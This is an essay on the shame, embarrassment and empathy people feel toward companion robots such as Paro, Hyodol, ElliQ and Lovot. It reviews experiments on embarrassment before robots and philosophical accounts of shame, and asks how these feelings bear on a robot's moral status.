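# Shame, embarrassment and empathy toward companion robots, and their bearing on moral status

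## Companion robots, social emotions and moral status

A companion robot is a physical robot designed to keep someone company over months or years. People who live with these robots can grow attached to them. People also feel embarrassed in front of robots and sorry for them, sometimes while insisting that the robots aren't conscious. Psychologists and engineers study how these feelings arise. Philosophers ask whether the feelings have any bearing on moral status, that is, on whether a robot counts morally for its own sake. These two questions are easily confused.

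### The bathing case

An 80-year-old woman can no longer wash herself safely. At first, a machine with no face or voice helps her. It has a seat that lowers her into the bath and a jointed arm with a sponge, and she switches it off when she is dry. Later, a companion robot she has lived with for two years takes over the washing. It wishes her good morning, and she talks to it about her late husband and her quarrels with her sister. When it was away for a week being repaired, she found the flat hard to bear.

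The case is invented, but its elements are realistic. Broadbent (2017), in *Interactions With Robots*, a review of the field for psychologists, listed bathing among the physical tasks for which engineers were building robots for older people. She also reported that people wanted a fluffy robot for company but a more mechanical one to remind them of their medication, and that residents of a retirement village saw no need for a lifting robot to look human. In focus groups run by a University of New Hampshire laboratory, many older adults in memory care units preferred pet-like designs for a home companion, according to Fortune (2026). These preferences suggest that many people would want separate robots for bathing and company, whereas the woman in the case has one robot for both.

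In front of the mechanical arm, she may feel low about needing help at all, but she is unlikely to feel shy, since few people cover up in front of an appliance. In front of the companion robot, she might reach for the towel, or she might just as easily relax because it is familiar and has never made her feel foolish. She might feel sorry for it when soapy water gets into its casing, feel guilty after snapping at it, or hope that her daughter never hears how she talks to it. If she does blush, is that evidence about what she owes the robot, such as whether she would wrong it by trading it in for a newer model?

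Only one of the two machines has a voice and a manner, so they differ in more than her history with them. A difference in her feelings would therefore not prove that attachment was the cause. One would have to compare her robot with an identical new one to show that.

### Companion robots in use

Researchers usually use "robot" to mean an embodied machine with sensors that register its surroundings and actuators, such as motors, that let it act on them. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) gives roughly this definition and adds that a social robot is designed to interact with people socially, for example by responding to touch or chatting. Companion robots are social robots meant for long-term use, and many look nothing like people. A chatbot without a body is not a robot in this sense, though people can grow fond of it in similar ways.

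Some companion robots resemble pets. Paro, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal, moves and makes seal noises in response to touch, light and sound, and care homes use it with residents who have dementia. Moflin, from the electronics company Casio, is a furry robot that fits in the palm of a hand. It squeaks and squirms but does not speak, and over about fifty days its sounds and gestures adapt to the person who strokes and talks to it. Casio had sold more than 20,000 by the end of 2025, according to Nippon.com's *Aiming for Robots That "Support Each Other" and "Coexist"*.

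Other companion robots can talk. ElliQ looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head beside a touch screen, and it can start a conversation when its user walks into the room (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Forget Gen Z*). In South Korea, local authorities provide older people who live alone with Hyodol, a soft doll with the character of a grandchild, which converses partly through ChatGPT and partly from scripts. It is closer to a talking toy than to a machine that moves about the house. Its maker counted about 14,500 in use there in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI dolls bring comfort to lonely seniors in ageing South Korea*. Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company, designed the doll to act as though it needs its user, because many older Koreans feel empty once nobody needs them. In one of her scripts, the doll greets a user who has been out with the words "I waited for you all day".

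Neither figure is an exact count of people who live with a robot, because some Hyodols are in nursing homes and some Moflins are presumably no longer used. How long people keep using such a machine matters as much as how many buy one. Kaname Hayashi, whose company Groove X makes the companion robot Lovot, told an audience in Dubai in November 2026 that 90% of its users were still active after three years, whereas most users of older entertainment robots stop within three months. He put daily contact at 5.6 interactions of 9.5 minutes each, a little under an hour. Al Bayan's *90% of Lovot Users Still Interact With It After 3 Years* (2026) reported these figures without explaining what counts as an active user, and a founder has an incentive to present his best numbers. Even a much lower share would mean that some households have already used a Lovot for longer than the two years in the bathing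 case.

### Attachment and the social emotions

Attachment is a lasting emotional bond in which a person seeks the robot's company and feels distress at its loss. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old Hyodol user, seeks her doll's company. She told the news agency AFP that she never gets hurt when she is with it and that she prefers it to people. Evidence of distress comes from interviews, summarised by Broadbent, with people who had kept a healthcare robot at home for six weeks or more. They talked to it, rubbed its head, felt less alone in the house with it, and missed it once it had gone. Researchers also use the word "attachment" more loosely. In one study of children with Sony's robot dog Aibo, friendly play during a short session, along with the belief that the dog had a mind, counted as emotional attachment. A short session can show that a child likes the robot, but it is hardly enough to show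 a lasting bond.

A social emotion is one in which a person treats its object as someone who can judge, suffer or respond. In everyday speech, people confuse several of these emotions. Embarrassment is brief discomfort at being seen in an awkward or exposed position, as when a woman's towel slips while she is being helped to bathe. Shame is a deeper, painful sense of being a lesser person, in one's own eyes or another's. The woman feels shame if she lies in the bath thinking that someone who needs washing is not much of a person any more.

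Guilt concerns an act. A person who feels guilty believes she has done wrong, usually to someone, and often wants to make amends. A Hyodol user whose robot greets her with "I waited for you all day" may feel guilty for having gone to the shops, but not think less of herself as a person.

Empathy is sharing or understanding what another feels or seems to feel. Sympathy is concern for another's good, which a person can have without sharing the feeling. Some rest-home residents remarked that Paro, a robot seal, felt cold or had a rumbling tummy. They were attributing bodily states to it, which is at least a beginning of empathy. A resident who fetched it a blanket would also be showing sympathy.

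### Four directions of feeling

The woman's red face in the bathroom is not enough to show what she was embarrassed about, or for whom. There are at least four possibilities, and they involve quite different assumptions about the robot.

She may feel **shame or embarrassment before the robot**, reacting as if it could see her and perhaps think less of her. But real people may also be able to observe her through it. Hyodol users agree in advance that the company may share certain recordings, about such things as sleep, mood, meals and pain, with their welfare workers. A woman who covers herself in front of a robot's camera may be thinking of such people, in which case she is embarrassed before them because they might see her through the robot.

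The owner of a companion robot may feel **embarrassment on the robot's behalf**. For example, when a nurse visits, the robot might call the nurse by the wrong name and knock the soap into the bath. The owner has done nothing awkward herself, but she cringes for the robot as if it could lose face. Psychologists call this vicarious embarrassment, and some studies call it empathic embarrassment. If she cringes because the nurse will think her a fool for owning the robot, she is embarrassed for herself, and her embarrassment isn't vicarious.

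A person can feel **empathy for the robot** when no one is watching and she has done nothing embarrassing. If its arm catches in the door and it emits a cry, for example, she winces, responding to it as something that can be in pain.

Finally, she may feel **shame about being attached to a robot**. The onlookers are now her daughter, her neighbours or herself, not the robot. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower who has had an ElliQ for about four years, described a milder feeling to Quiroz-Gutierrez, closer to embarrassment than to shame: "You feel like a dummy at first talking to this thing." The feeling seems to have worn off as he came to feel that he had somebody living with him.

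Niemiec felt foolish talking to the ElliQ because he considered it a thing, whereas the woman who hides behind her towel is embarrassed because she reacts to her robot as more than a thing. A questionnaire with a single item for embarrassment would record the same answer from both of them. A rise or fall in "embarrassment around robots" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these reasons is behind it.

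### Whether an emotion occurs and whether it fits

Experimenters can establish whether people feel embarrassed in front of robots or wince on their behalf, and they have found signs of both. Whether these emotions are fitting is a separate question. An emotion is fitting when its object has the feature that the person feeling it takes it to have. Fear of a dog, for example, is fitting only if the dog is dangerous, though fear of a harmless dog is just as real.

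In the bathroom example, empathy is fitting only if the robot feels something, and vicarious embarrassment is fitting only if a robot can be in an embarrassing position. Embarrassment in front of the robot is fitting if the robot can see her in the sense that matters to embarrassment, but philosophers disagree about what that sense is. Shame about the attachment is different because it is fitting only if loving a robot makes her a lesser person, and a complete description of the robot's inner workings might not settle that.

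People can feel for a robot without believing that it feels, and that belief is also distinct from whether their feeling is fitting. The same residents who spoke of Paro's emotions also spoke of it as an artificial object, and Aibo owners in online forums wrote about their dog's batteries as well as its personality. Broadbent also describes a 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues in which people rated the minds of various beings. The ratings fell along two dimensions, agency, which includes thought, memory and self-control, and experience, which includes pain, fear, pleasure and embarrassment. People gave a robot a moderate amount of agency and very little experience. If people still see robots this way, they would find it easier to believe that a robot forms a judgement of the woman in the bath than that one suffers when its arm is caught. But the survey predates robots that can hold a conversation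 through a language model, and it measured people's beliefs about robots rather than what robots are actually like.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to a thing, or giving it a human-like design that invites people to do so. Nyholm and colleagues report an ongoing disagreement about it. Some ethicists regard it as a mistake that opens the way to deception, while other ethicists and many social roboticists consider it useful or fitting. It could be useful without being fitting. For example, greeting Paro, a robotic seal, like a pet may calm a resident with dementia whether or not the robot has a mind.

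### Moral status and the two questions

A being has moral status, or moral standing, if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Philosophers also call such a being a moral patient. A vase has no moral status, so smashing it may wrong its owner but not the vase itself.

We can have good reasons to treat a thing well even if it has no moral status. An indirect reason rests on the interests or character of someone else. If the woman's nephew kicks her robot for fun, he hurts her, and he may be making himself a crueller man. Both are reasons for him to stop, even if the robot feels nothing.

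On the property view, a being's moral status depends on its properties, such as whether it can feel. People who hold this view can disagree about which properties matter and whether imitating them is enough to give a robot moral status.

The relational view can mean either that a being gets its moral status from how others relate to it, or that how they relate to it first reveals a status it already has.

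On the property view, the identical robot in its box has the same moral status as the woman's own robot, unless two years of use have changed what hers is like. On the relational view, the two may differ in status simply because she has shared her home with only one of them.

The case raises a psychological question and a philosophical one. The psychological question is whether close attachment changes the shame, embarrassment or empathy that people feel toward a robot, which experiments and interviews can answer, at least in principle. The philosophical question is whether these feelings and relationships have any bearing on the robot's moral status. One possible answer is that the feelings are evidence of status, so that when the woman pities the robot, she is recognizing a status it already had. Another is that the relationship confers status, so that living with the robot for two years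 has made it something she can wrong. Or the feelings and the relationship may have no bearing on status, in which case she and her daughter can discuss whether her life with the robot is a good one, and whether it is anything to be ashamed of, without first settling the robot's moral status.

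## Experiments on embarrassment in front of robots

The psychologist Rowland Miller championed the social evaluation model of embarrassment, which holds that awkward events embarrass people because they expect others to think badly of them. A man who spills soup on his shirt is more likely to blush at a wedding than at home alone. Psychologists have competing accounts of embarrassment, but this one has guided much of the experimental work on robots and makes fairly definite predictions.

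The model concerns what a person expects, so her beliefs about the robot matter more than its real abilities. If the woman in the bath thinks her robot has no opinions, its presence should not add to her embarrassment. If she partly treats it as someone, she should be more embarrassed the more she feels it can form a view of her. A robot with a face should then embarrass her more than a plain machine but less than a nurse. A robot that voices a low opinion of her should increase her embarrassment, provided she takes its words for an opinion. If she suspects that somebody at the company is watching through its camera, she should be embarrassed whatever she thinks of the robot. These predictions are about what she will feel and don't settle whether the feeling is fitting.

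### A box, a still robot and an animated robot

Bartneck, Bleeker and colleagues (2010), in *The influence of robot anthropomorphism on the feelings of embarrassment*, applied the model to 44 students at Eindhoven University of Technology, who thought they were trying out a medical machine. The researchers were concerned that fear of embarrassment keeps some people from seeking medical care. In an earlier study by Harris, 57% of participants said it had done so for complaints they believed to be serious. If a machine could examine people without embarrassing them, some might seek help sooner.

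The students were aged 18 to 22, and 36 of them were men. Each was alone in a room with one of three machines. One was a laboratory box for recording biofeedback signals, with blinking lights, cables and two loudspeakers. The others were two versions of one robot, the Philips iCat, which has a movable face and wore a band with a red cross. For some students the iCat stayed still and gave curt commands such as "Read first line". For others it followed them with its head and eyes, moved its eyebrows and lips, and spoke in whole sentences. All three machines had the same synthetic voice.

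In the experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, a machine gave each student an eye test, then asked the student to undress for an accurate weight, and then to take a rectal temperature. It repeated each request up to three times if the student held back. An experimenter in the next room controlled the machine by the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe is acting by itself. The researchers hid their cameras because earlier work had shown that the presence of strangers changes how embarrassed people are. They let the students lock the door because people in a pilot test had hesitated to undress for fear that somebody might walk in.

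None of the 44 students undressed completely. According to the paper's table, 18 stripped to their underwear and three took nothing off. Nine completed the temperature measurement. Seven students later declined to release their videos, which left 37 for the analysis. Two experimenters counted behaviours that psychologists treat as signs of embarrassment. The students also used seven-point scales to rate how much embarrassment, shame and anxiety they had felt, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into one score.

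| Mean per student | Box | Still robot | Animated robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand movements | 0.60 | 2.73 | 2.46 |
| Posture shifts | 0.27 | 2.73 | 3.08 |
| Nervous smiles | 1.53 | 0.67 | 2.69 |
| Sideways glances | 0.73 | 1.67 | 1.23 |
| Downward glances | 0.60 | 4.27 | 4.00 |
| Head turned away | 1.80 | 4.20 | 3.15 |
| Touches to the face | 1.07 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Self-reported embarrassment | 2.22 | 3.16 | 2.77 |

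The type of machine had a statistically significant effect on hand movements, posture shifts, nervous smiles and downward glances. The videos were too poor to judge eye movements reliably, and the two coders often disagreed about them, so the hand movements and posture shifts are better evidence. The difference in self-reported embarrassment was not statistically significant (p < 0.10; the usual threshold is 0.05).

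Bartneck and colleagues suggested that the students more readily expected the robot to think badly of them because it seemed more like a person than the box did. If that were the whole explanation, the animated robot should have embarrassed them most. Students did smile nervously most often with it, but they reported less embarrassment than with the still robot and showed five of the seven behaviours less often. The still robot also gave its orders brusquely, which may have made undressing in front of it more awkward. With only 10 to 14 students per machine in the analysis, the difference between the two robots could easily be due to chance. The results fit the idea that a machine with a face embarrasses people more than a box does, but they are not evidence that embarrassment keeps rising as the machine becomes more lifelike.

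It is also unclear how much of the fidgeting, if any, came from embarrassment. People may fidget more in front of anything with a face because they treat it as a conversation partner. Bartneck and colleagues trusted the behaviour more than the ratings, reasoning that embarrassed people may not want to admit it. That is reasonable, but it means the main result depends on movements that could have more than one cause.

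### Robots compared with people

The Eindhoven experiment did not include a nurse, so it could not show whether a robot is less embarrassing than a person. Pitardi, Wirtz and colleagues made that comparison in *Service robots, agency and embarrassing service encounters*, though only with imagined scenes. They asked 166 people online to imagine describing their symptoms of either haemorrhoids or gastritis to a clinic receptionist, shown in a photograph as either a human or a robot. With haemorrhoids, people expected to feel much less embarrassed in front of the robot (3.97 on a seven-point scale) than in front of the human (6.05). With gastritis, the gap was smaller (3.07 for the robot and 3.80 for the human).

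Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, examined whether people use robots to avoid embarrassment. In the first of five studies, the only one in which participants met a robot, 98 students had to fetch a product from either a student assistant in one room or a robot in another, knowing they would have to name the product. Some had to fetch whichever they found most embarrassing of a chlamydia self-test, a sex toy and haemorrhoid cream, and 75% of them chose the robot. Others had to fetch whichever they found least embarrassing of a COVID-19 self-test, a massage ball and hand cream, and 32% of them chose the robot. The researchers reported a large effect, with an eta squared (the share of variation in responses associated with the factor under study) of 0.43.

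The second study ran a real advertising campaign shown to 11,815 Facebook users in Britain. An advertisement for a body-fat check "to prevent overweight and obesity" had a click rate of 1.26% when it pictured a robot adviser and 0.74% when it pictured a human one. When the wording was about fitness and diet, the rates were 0.93% and 0.73%, which was not a significant difference. The effect for the more embarrassing overweight wording was small (0.03). If the four advertisements reached similar numbers of people, each received only a few dozen clicks, and some people who clicked on the robot may just have been curious.

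The remaining three studies used photographs and imagined scenes. In one, 380 people imagined a restaurant host turning them away, either because they had forgotten to book or because the restaurant was full. The host was either a person or Pepper, a white humanoid robot with large eyes. Those who imagined forgetting to book were slightly more willing to try the owners' other restaurant when Pepper turned them away than when a person did (3.77 against 3.50 on a seven-point scale, effect size 0.02). When the restaurant was full, the type of host made no reliable difference.

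In another experiment, 407 people imagined collecting antibiotics from a pharmacy after seeing a photograph of either the robot Pepper or a human pharmacist. When the antibiotics were for a sexually transmitted disease, people were slightly more willing to get them from Pepper (5.48 against 5.15, effect size 0.01). When they were for an ear infection, people preferred the human, and the difference was larger (5.94 against 5.24, effect size 0.06). People therefore preferred the robot only for the illness they were more likely to want to hide.

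These results are weaker evidence about embarrassment than they may seem. In the laboratory, restaurant and pharmacy studies, Holthöwer and van Doorn asked participants about their embarrassment before showing them whether a robot or a person would serve them, to check that a chlamydia test was more embarrassing than hand cream. They compared robots and people only on participants' choices, intentions and, in the pharmacy, feeling of being judged, so participants may have preferred the robot and still felt embarrassed in front of it.

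### Who is doing the judging

Feeling judged is closer to Miller's model than a shopping choice is. In the pharmacy study, Holthöwer and van Doorn asked participants how much they agreed with statements about, for example, worrying that others would evaluate them badly. Those collecting the embarrassing medicine scored 4.10 with the human pharmacist and 2.77 with the robot (effect size 0.11). For the ear infection, there was no real difference between the scores, which were 2.10 with the human and 2.21 with the robot.

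The researchers then ran a mediation analysis to test whether the results were consistent with a chain of causes in which the robot makes people feel less judged, and feeling less judged makes them more willing to collect the medicine. The results were consistent with this chain for the embarrassing medicine (95% confidence interval for the indirect effect 0.21 to 0.49), but not for the ear infection. Participants were randomly assigned to see the robot or not, so it is safe to say that the robot made them feel less judged. Some other difference between participants could still explain why those who felt judged were also more reluctant, because feeling judged was not randomly assigned.

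Pitardi and colleagues also examined why robots have this effect. Their third study asked 121 participants to imagine collecting an anti-fungal treatment for the genitals, and again people expected less embarrassment with a robot pharmacist (2.97) than with a human one (4.09). Participants also rated the pharmacist on Gray and colleagues' two dimensions of mind: agency, which here included forming opinions, and experience, which Pitardi and colleagues called emotion. They rated the robot lower on both, but only agency reliably predicted embarrassment, which was about 0.31 points higher for each extra point of agency.

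The social evaluation model predicts this result, because a judge needs opinions but does not need to be able to suffer. The result also suggests that the embarrassment people feel before a robot and the pity they feel for it depend on different beliefs about it. Pitardi and colleagues also claimed that agency explains the whole effect, because the difference between the robot and the human was no longer significant once they controlled for agency. However, they estimated the remaining difference at 0.66 points less embarrassment with the robot, and the confidence interval, from 1.7 points less to 0.45 points more, is wide enough to leave room for other causes.

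They had got the idea from interviews with 40 people in Western countries who had recently had an embarrassing experience as customers. When asked to imagine a robot in the employee's place, nearly all said it would be easier because a robot does not judge. A 33-year-old health consultant said, "He will not think: What kind of a crazy guy is this?" But many were less comfortable with robots that looked human. A 46-year-old man said Pepper's big eyes reminded him of a person and made him feel insecure, and he worried that it might shout about his haemorrhoid cream across the shop.

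The shouting would embarrass him in front of the other customers, and several interviewees similarly worried that other people might learn their business through the machine. A 28-year-old woman had asked Siri about an illness and could not switch it off when it answered loudly. A 27-year-old engineer said that a busy employee would soon forget him, whereas "a robot does not forget".

*Are you embarrassed?* (Choi, Kim and Kwak, 2014) compared autonomous robots with tele-operated ones, which a person controls from elsewhere. *Embarrassment in HRI* (Salem and Sumi, 2026), on human-robot interaction, cites its finding that the tele-operated robots caused more embarrassment. In a related experiment with 36 people and robot interviewers, *The autonomy levels and the human intervention levels of robots* (2014), participants rated the autonomous robots as more intelligent, but the tele-operated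 ones gave them a stronger sense of somebody being present. The difference in embarrassment is therefore better explained by people having the operator in mind than by how intelligent the robots seemed.

Embarrassment seems to depend more on believing that somebody is watching than on actually being watched. The observer could see the Eindhoven students in their underwear, but they did not know he was there. If the woman in the bath wrongly suspects that her robot is sending pictures to the manufacturer, she believes somebody is watching when nobody is.

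### More and less human-like robots

If people feel judged by whatever seems able to form opinions, a more human-like robot should make them feel more judged. Holthöwer and van Doorn tested this in their last study by repeating the pharmacy scene with 703 people and two robots, Jia Jia, which looks like a young woman, and one that was plainly a machine. When the medicine was embarrassing, people felt more judged by Jia Jia than by the machine-like robot (2.87 against 2.34) and were less willing to collect the medicine from an identical robot at the counter (5.15 against 5.56). Both effects were small, at 0.02. The results were consistent with the human-like robot seeming more like a living presence, which made people feel more judged and therefore less willing to go in.

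This agrees better with Bartneck and colleagues' explanation than the self-reports they collected do, but the comparison has a problem. When participants rated how human-like the robots were, Jia Jia scored only 2.52 out of 7 and the machine 2.34. Either the robots looked less different to the participants than to the experimenters, or the scale did not capture what the participants noticed. Holthöwer and van Doorn also summarise an experiment that included a human pharmacist. Willingness to collect the medicine was 6.03 with the machine-like robot, 5.75 with the human and 5.58 with the human-like robot, so a robot that closely resembles a person may have no advantage over a human pharmacist. However, some people may find such robots eerie, which would make them less willing to collect the medicine even if they did not feel judged.

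### A robot that ridicules people

Salem and Sumi had a robot openly express a low opinion of participants, rather than stay silent and leave them to guess what it thought. They recruited 96 students, half of them women, at Future University Hakodate in Japan, accepting only those who described themselves as shy. The robot was Furhat, a head with a human-like or anime-style face projected onto it from behind. An assistant operated it out of sight, and the researchers did not tell the students about him.

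After five minutes of free conversation, the robot interviewed the student about five famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *The Scream*, and asked which one the student disliked most. Whatever the answer, the robot expressed surprise and claimed that this painting was the best of the five and the one art students liked most. Researchers call this a failure of meshing, in which people find that they have misunderstood the situation or one another's roles, as when a shopper mistakes another customer for an assistant. The robot then responded in one of three ways. The neutral robot said, "Ok, I got it," the empathic one told the student not to worry, and the ridiculing one said, "Maybe it's because you do not know much about art."

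Salem and Sumi had the students rate several emotions on seven-point scales, gave them a separate questionnaire about how embarrassed they had been, and recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The table shows heart rate and skin conductance as changes from a period of rest.

| Mean | Neutral | Empathic | Ridiculing | Human-like face | Anime face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
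| Embarrassment | 3.06 | 2.84 | 2.72 | 3.08 | 2.67 |
| Shame | 2.44 | 2.53 | 2.28 | 2.46 | 2.38 |
| Anxiety | 3.59 | 3.41 | 3.28 | 3.67 | 3.19 |
| Embarrassment questionnaire | 17.8 | 16.5 | 18.3 | 18.1 | 17.0 |
| Change in heart rate | 4.40 | 3.47 | −3.91 | −2.00 | 4.51 |
| Change in skin conductance | 3.70 | 2.70 | 4.96 | 3.84 | 3.73 |

None of these differences was significant. The closest to significance was the difference in heart rate between the two types of face (p = 0.058), but it went in the unexpected direction. Heart rate rose with the anime face and fell with the human-like one. Salem and Sumi suggested that the human-like face might still have been more embarrassing, because other work had found that men's heart rates fall when they are embarrassed. This explanation is difficult to test because it can count either a rise or a fall in heart rate as embarrassment. The men who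 met the human-like face also happened to be more prone to embarrassment, according to a questionnaire, than those who met the anime face.

The authors nevertheless concluded that they had induced embarrassment and that the anime face had reduced it. They relied partly on how the students talked. The most common response was to justify the choice of painting (22% of coded responses), followed by changing the subject (19%). People do both when embarrassed, but also when somebody disagrees with them about art. No group of students had the same conversation without the awkward moment, so it is unclear how much of the talking or sweating that moment caused. During the resting measurements, the students sat quietly and listened to calming music, and almost any conversation would be more arousing than that.

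The robot's attitude had much clearer effects on other emotions. The ridiculing robot caused more disgust (4.25, against 2.47 for the neutral robot and 2.31 for the empathic one) and less joy. It also surprised students more than the neutral robot did. Although the students reacted to the insult, their direct ratings suggested that it embarrassed them, if anything, slightly less than "Ok, I got it." Salem and Sumi thought that surprise might have distracted the students from their embarrassment. Perhaps the students also took the remark as rudeness from a machine whose opinion of them didn't matter. The social evaluation model would then predict little embarrassment, even if the insult annoyed them. With 32 students for each attitude, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

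### Strangers, short encounters and imagined scenes

These experiments suggest that people are less embarrassed in front of a robot than in front of a person, and more embarrassed in front of a robot with a face than in front of a plain box. The evidence for the comparison with people is stronger because two research groups found similar results in several samples, though they mostly asked participants to imagine the encounter. The evidence for the comparison with a box comes mainly from the movements of 37 students. None of the experiments measured people's actual embarrassment in front of a box, a robot and a person under the same conditions.

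Most of the participants were also young. The average age in the online experiments ranged from about 25 to 34, and the laboratory studies used students. Bartneck and colleagues thought that older people might feel differently about nudity, and proposed repeating their experiment in older people's homes. Among the oldest people Pitardi and colleagues interviewed, a retired woman of 82 liked that a robot would not judge her, while another, aged 79, preferred to discuss intimate matters with an employee she could trust.

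Robots have also changed. Pitardi and colleagues finished their study in 2021, before most people had talked to a chatbot built on a large language model, and several of their interviewees assumed that machines do not think. People who have since had long conversations with these chatbots may be less sure, and if the social evaluation model is right, they should then find a talking robot more embarrassing. Salem and Sumi's study is recent, but their robot spoke lines that people had prepared.

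Above all, the robots were unfamiliar to the participants. Students in Hakodate had only five minutes with theirs, and Holthöwer and van Doorn noted that they had studied only first encounters and could not say whether the effect would last. For some people, this unfamiliarity was part of the appeal. A 28-year-old shop assistant told Pitardi and colleagues that she would be less embarrassed with a robot doctor because "I have no history with the robot", because it would not know her personally, and because she would never run into it in the street. The woman in the bath, by contrast, has a long history with her robot and will see it again.

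## Whether shame needs an observer with a mind

A person who is embarrassed in front of a robot seems to be treating it as an observer. Shame may not require one, because people can feel ashamed when they know they are alone. If the woman in the bath feels ashamed while her robot washes her, she may be ashamed before the robot, before people who might see her through its camera, or only before herself. Philosophers disagree about the part other people play in shame, and their accounts differ on what she must take the robot to be.

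### Sartre's keyhole

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a man peering through a keyhole out of jealousy or curiosity, too absorbed in the scene behind the door to think about himself. Then the man hears footsteps in the corridor and feels ashamed. He suddenly sees himself as somebody in the corridor would, as a man spying at a door. Sartre called this experience "the look".

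Zahavi (2012), in *Self, Consciousness, and Shame*, explains that Sartre concluded from such cases that an ashamed person relates to herself through somebody else and briefly accepts that person's view of her. The view need not be unfavourable, because she is ashamed of being an object for another person at all. Sartre similarly saw clothing as an attempt to see others without being seen. The woman who reaches for her towel would be an example.

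The man may look up and find that the footsteps were a false alarm, yet still feel ashamed. He may give up spying, or carry on with his heart pounding and listen for a creak on the stairs. If shame is always shame before another person, it is unclear who that person was here. Sartre answered that the man was mistaken only in thinking somebody was in the corridor at that moment. The false alarm still reminded him, correctly, that other people can look at him. Not everyone finds this convincing, and *Bad Faith and the Other* (2011) notes that commentators disagree about what Sartre wanted the example to convey.

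Sartre thought that people could feel looked at without seeing anyone's eyes. Soldiers crawling through undergrowth hide from a farmhouse on a hill as they would from a sentry, and a moving curtain can have the same effect. A robot's camera presumably could too. But for Sartre the look belongs to another consciousness. If the robot isn't conscious, someone who blushes in front of it is making the same mistake as Sartre's man at the keyhole, who feels ashamed because he wrongly believes that someone is watching him.

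Laing, in *Ordinary Self-Consciousness as Philosophical Problem*, keeps part of this account without Sartre's wider theory of consciousness. He argues that looking at someone does something to her, much as touching her would. She has to respond, and even ignoring the person looking at her takes effort. He quotes Simone Weil's remark that stepping aside for a passer-by is not the same as stepping aside to avoid a billboard.

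Laing treats some other kinds of self-consciousness as derived from this one, including what people feel in front of a CCTV camera. He explains in detail the case of a person waiting outside a restaurant for a date. She is bracing for the other person's gaze as she might brace for a blow, and nobody would do that if there were no blows. Discomfort in front of a mindless robot could be derived in a similar way, as a reaction learned from being around people. But unlike a CCTV camera, a companion robot turns its head, says good morning and waits for an answer, which puts a person under at least some of the pressure to respond that Laing describes.

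### A real audience, an imagined one or none

The philosopher and psychologist Rom Harré held that people feel ashamed when they realise that others have noticed their moral infraction, and embarrassed when others have noticed a breach of manners. On this account, the robot matters to the woman's shame only if it can be aware of what she has done. Zahavi objects that people also feel ashamed when they are alone, and of things that break no moral rule, such as a disability. The woman's shame about needing someone to wash her would be of this second kind.

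An audience seems more important to embarrassment than to shame. In *Shame and the Internalized Other*, Montes Sánchez (2015) holds that embarrassment always involves a real or supposed audience, and that it disappears once a person learns that nobody saw or heard her. Shame can begin after the audience has left, as in an example Montes Sánchez borrows from the philosopher Peter Goldie. A man gets drunk at an office party, climbs on a table and sings. He enjoys himself at the time and is ashamed only the next morning, when he realises that his colleagues were laughing at him.

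In *Shame and Necessity*, Bernard Williams explained solitary shame through an internalized other, an onlooker whom the ashamed person imagines. His example was Ajax in Sophocles' tragedy. Ajax has disgraced himself, and although his wife and servants support him, he cannot bear to face his absent father, a celebrated warrior. Williams thought the father stood for the world Ajax wanted to live in and the man he wanted to be. He described such an onlooker as "potentially somebody rather than nobody", and as someone the ashamed person respects.

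On Williams's account, the robot could make the woman ashamed without seeing or thinking anything. It would only have to remind her of somebody whose respect she wants, such as the husband she often talks to it about, and she would then be ashamed before him.

Montes Sánchez thinks Williams is too restrictive about who can shame us. In her view, everybody can shame us to some degree unless we withdraw that power from them, for example through contempt. If people also give that power to anything that talks to them, a companion robot could shame them until they reminded themselves that it was a machine. The students whom the robot ridiculed in Hakodate may have reminded themselves of this.

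Other philosophers think that shame requires no audience, even an imagined one. Deonna and Teroni's *Shame's Guilt Disproved* opens with Democritus's advice to feel shame much more before oneself than before others. As Zahavi presents their account, a person is ashamed when she sees herself as unable to live up, even minimally, to a value she cares about. She has to step back and evaluate herself, but nobody else has to. If the woman has always valued managing on her own, she may be ashamed simply because she no longer can. On this account, she would feel the same shame when the faceless mechanical arm washed her.

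Zahavi accepts that people can judge themselves in private, but he thinks that being ashamed in front of someone feels different. He imagines a father who slaps his young daughter and feels guilty, then notices that the head of her kindergarten has been watching. Zahavi also cites a 2002 study by Smith and colleagues, who had people read about a character's moral transgression and imagine what the character felt. Readers attributed more shame to the character when there was a witness than when nobody knew. If the character had violated personal standards, just being reminded of somebody who would disapprove increased the shame readers attributed. An audience therefore seems to intensify shame but not to be necessary for it, although the readers reported only what they thought a character would feel.

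People can also mind being seen by someone who thinks no worse of them. In *The self of shame*, Deonna and Teroni use "social shame" for what someone feels when others see her doing something she would prefer to do alone. The psychiatrist Erwin Straus similarly distinguished shame that protects a person's intimate life from shame that protects her reputation. A robot that does not judge may spare people worry about their reputation, but it might not help a woman who does not want anyone, even someone kind, to see her naked.

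### If the robot is offline

The woman's daughter could try to find out whom her mother feels ashamed in front of. Suppose she disconnects the robot from the internet, stops it from recording, and convinces her mother of both. The robot can still guide the sponge and hold a conversation. If the shame fades, her mother was probably ashamed of being seen by people who might have watched the recordings. If it does not, the daughter could switch the robot off, leave it facing the bath, and let the old mechanical arm do the washing. Finally, she could move the robot to another room.

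| Whom the woman is ashamed before | Robot offline but running | Robot switched off, facing the bath | Robot in another room |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who may see its recordings | Shame should fade | Shame should fade | Shame should fade |
| The robot itself | Shame should remain | Shame should fade | Shame should fade |
| An imagined person the robot stands in for | Shame should remain | Shame may remain | Shame should weaken |
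| Only herself | Shame should remain | Shame should remain | Shame should remain |

These predictions assume that her feelings follow her beliefs, but the keyhole example suggests that they may not. She may still blush out of habit in front of a robot she knows is switched off. Also, a robot that records nothing will not remember the bath tomorrow, and that might comfort her even if she never thought about the manufacturer. To separate the two explanations, her daughter would have to keep the robot offline but leave its memory working.

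If the shame persists after the disconnection but disappears when the robot is switched off, the woman is probably responding to the robot itself, though perhaps not as she would to a person. Ferro (2022), in *Meeting the Gaze of the Robot*, argues that people experience a robot's gaze as similar but not identical to a human one. Ferro attributes the difference to the whole body, not just the eyes. A person with a prosthetic eye still seems to look at us as a human does, whereas plastic eyes in a plastic body seem to look at us as a robot does.

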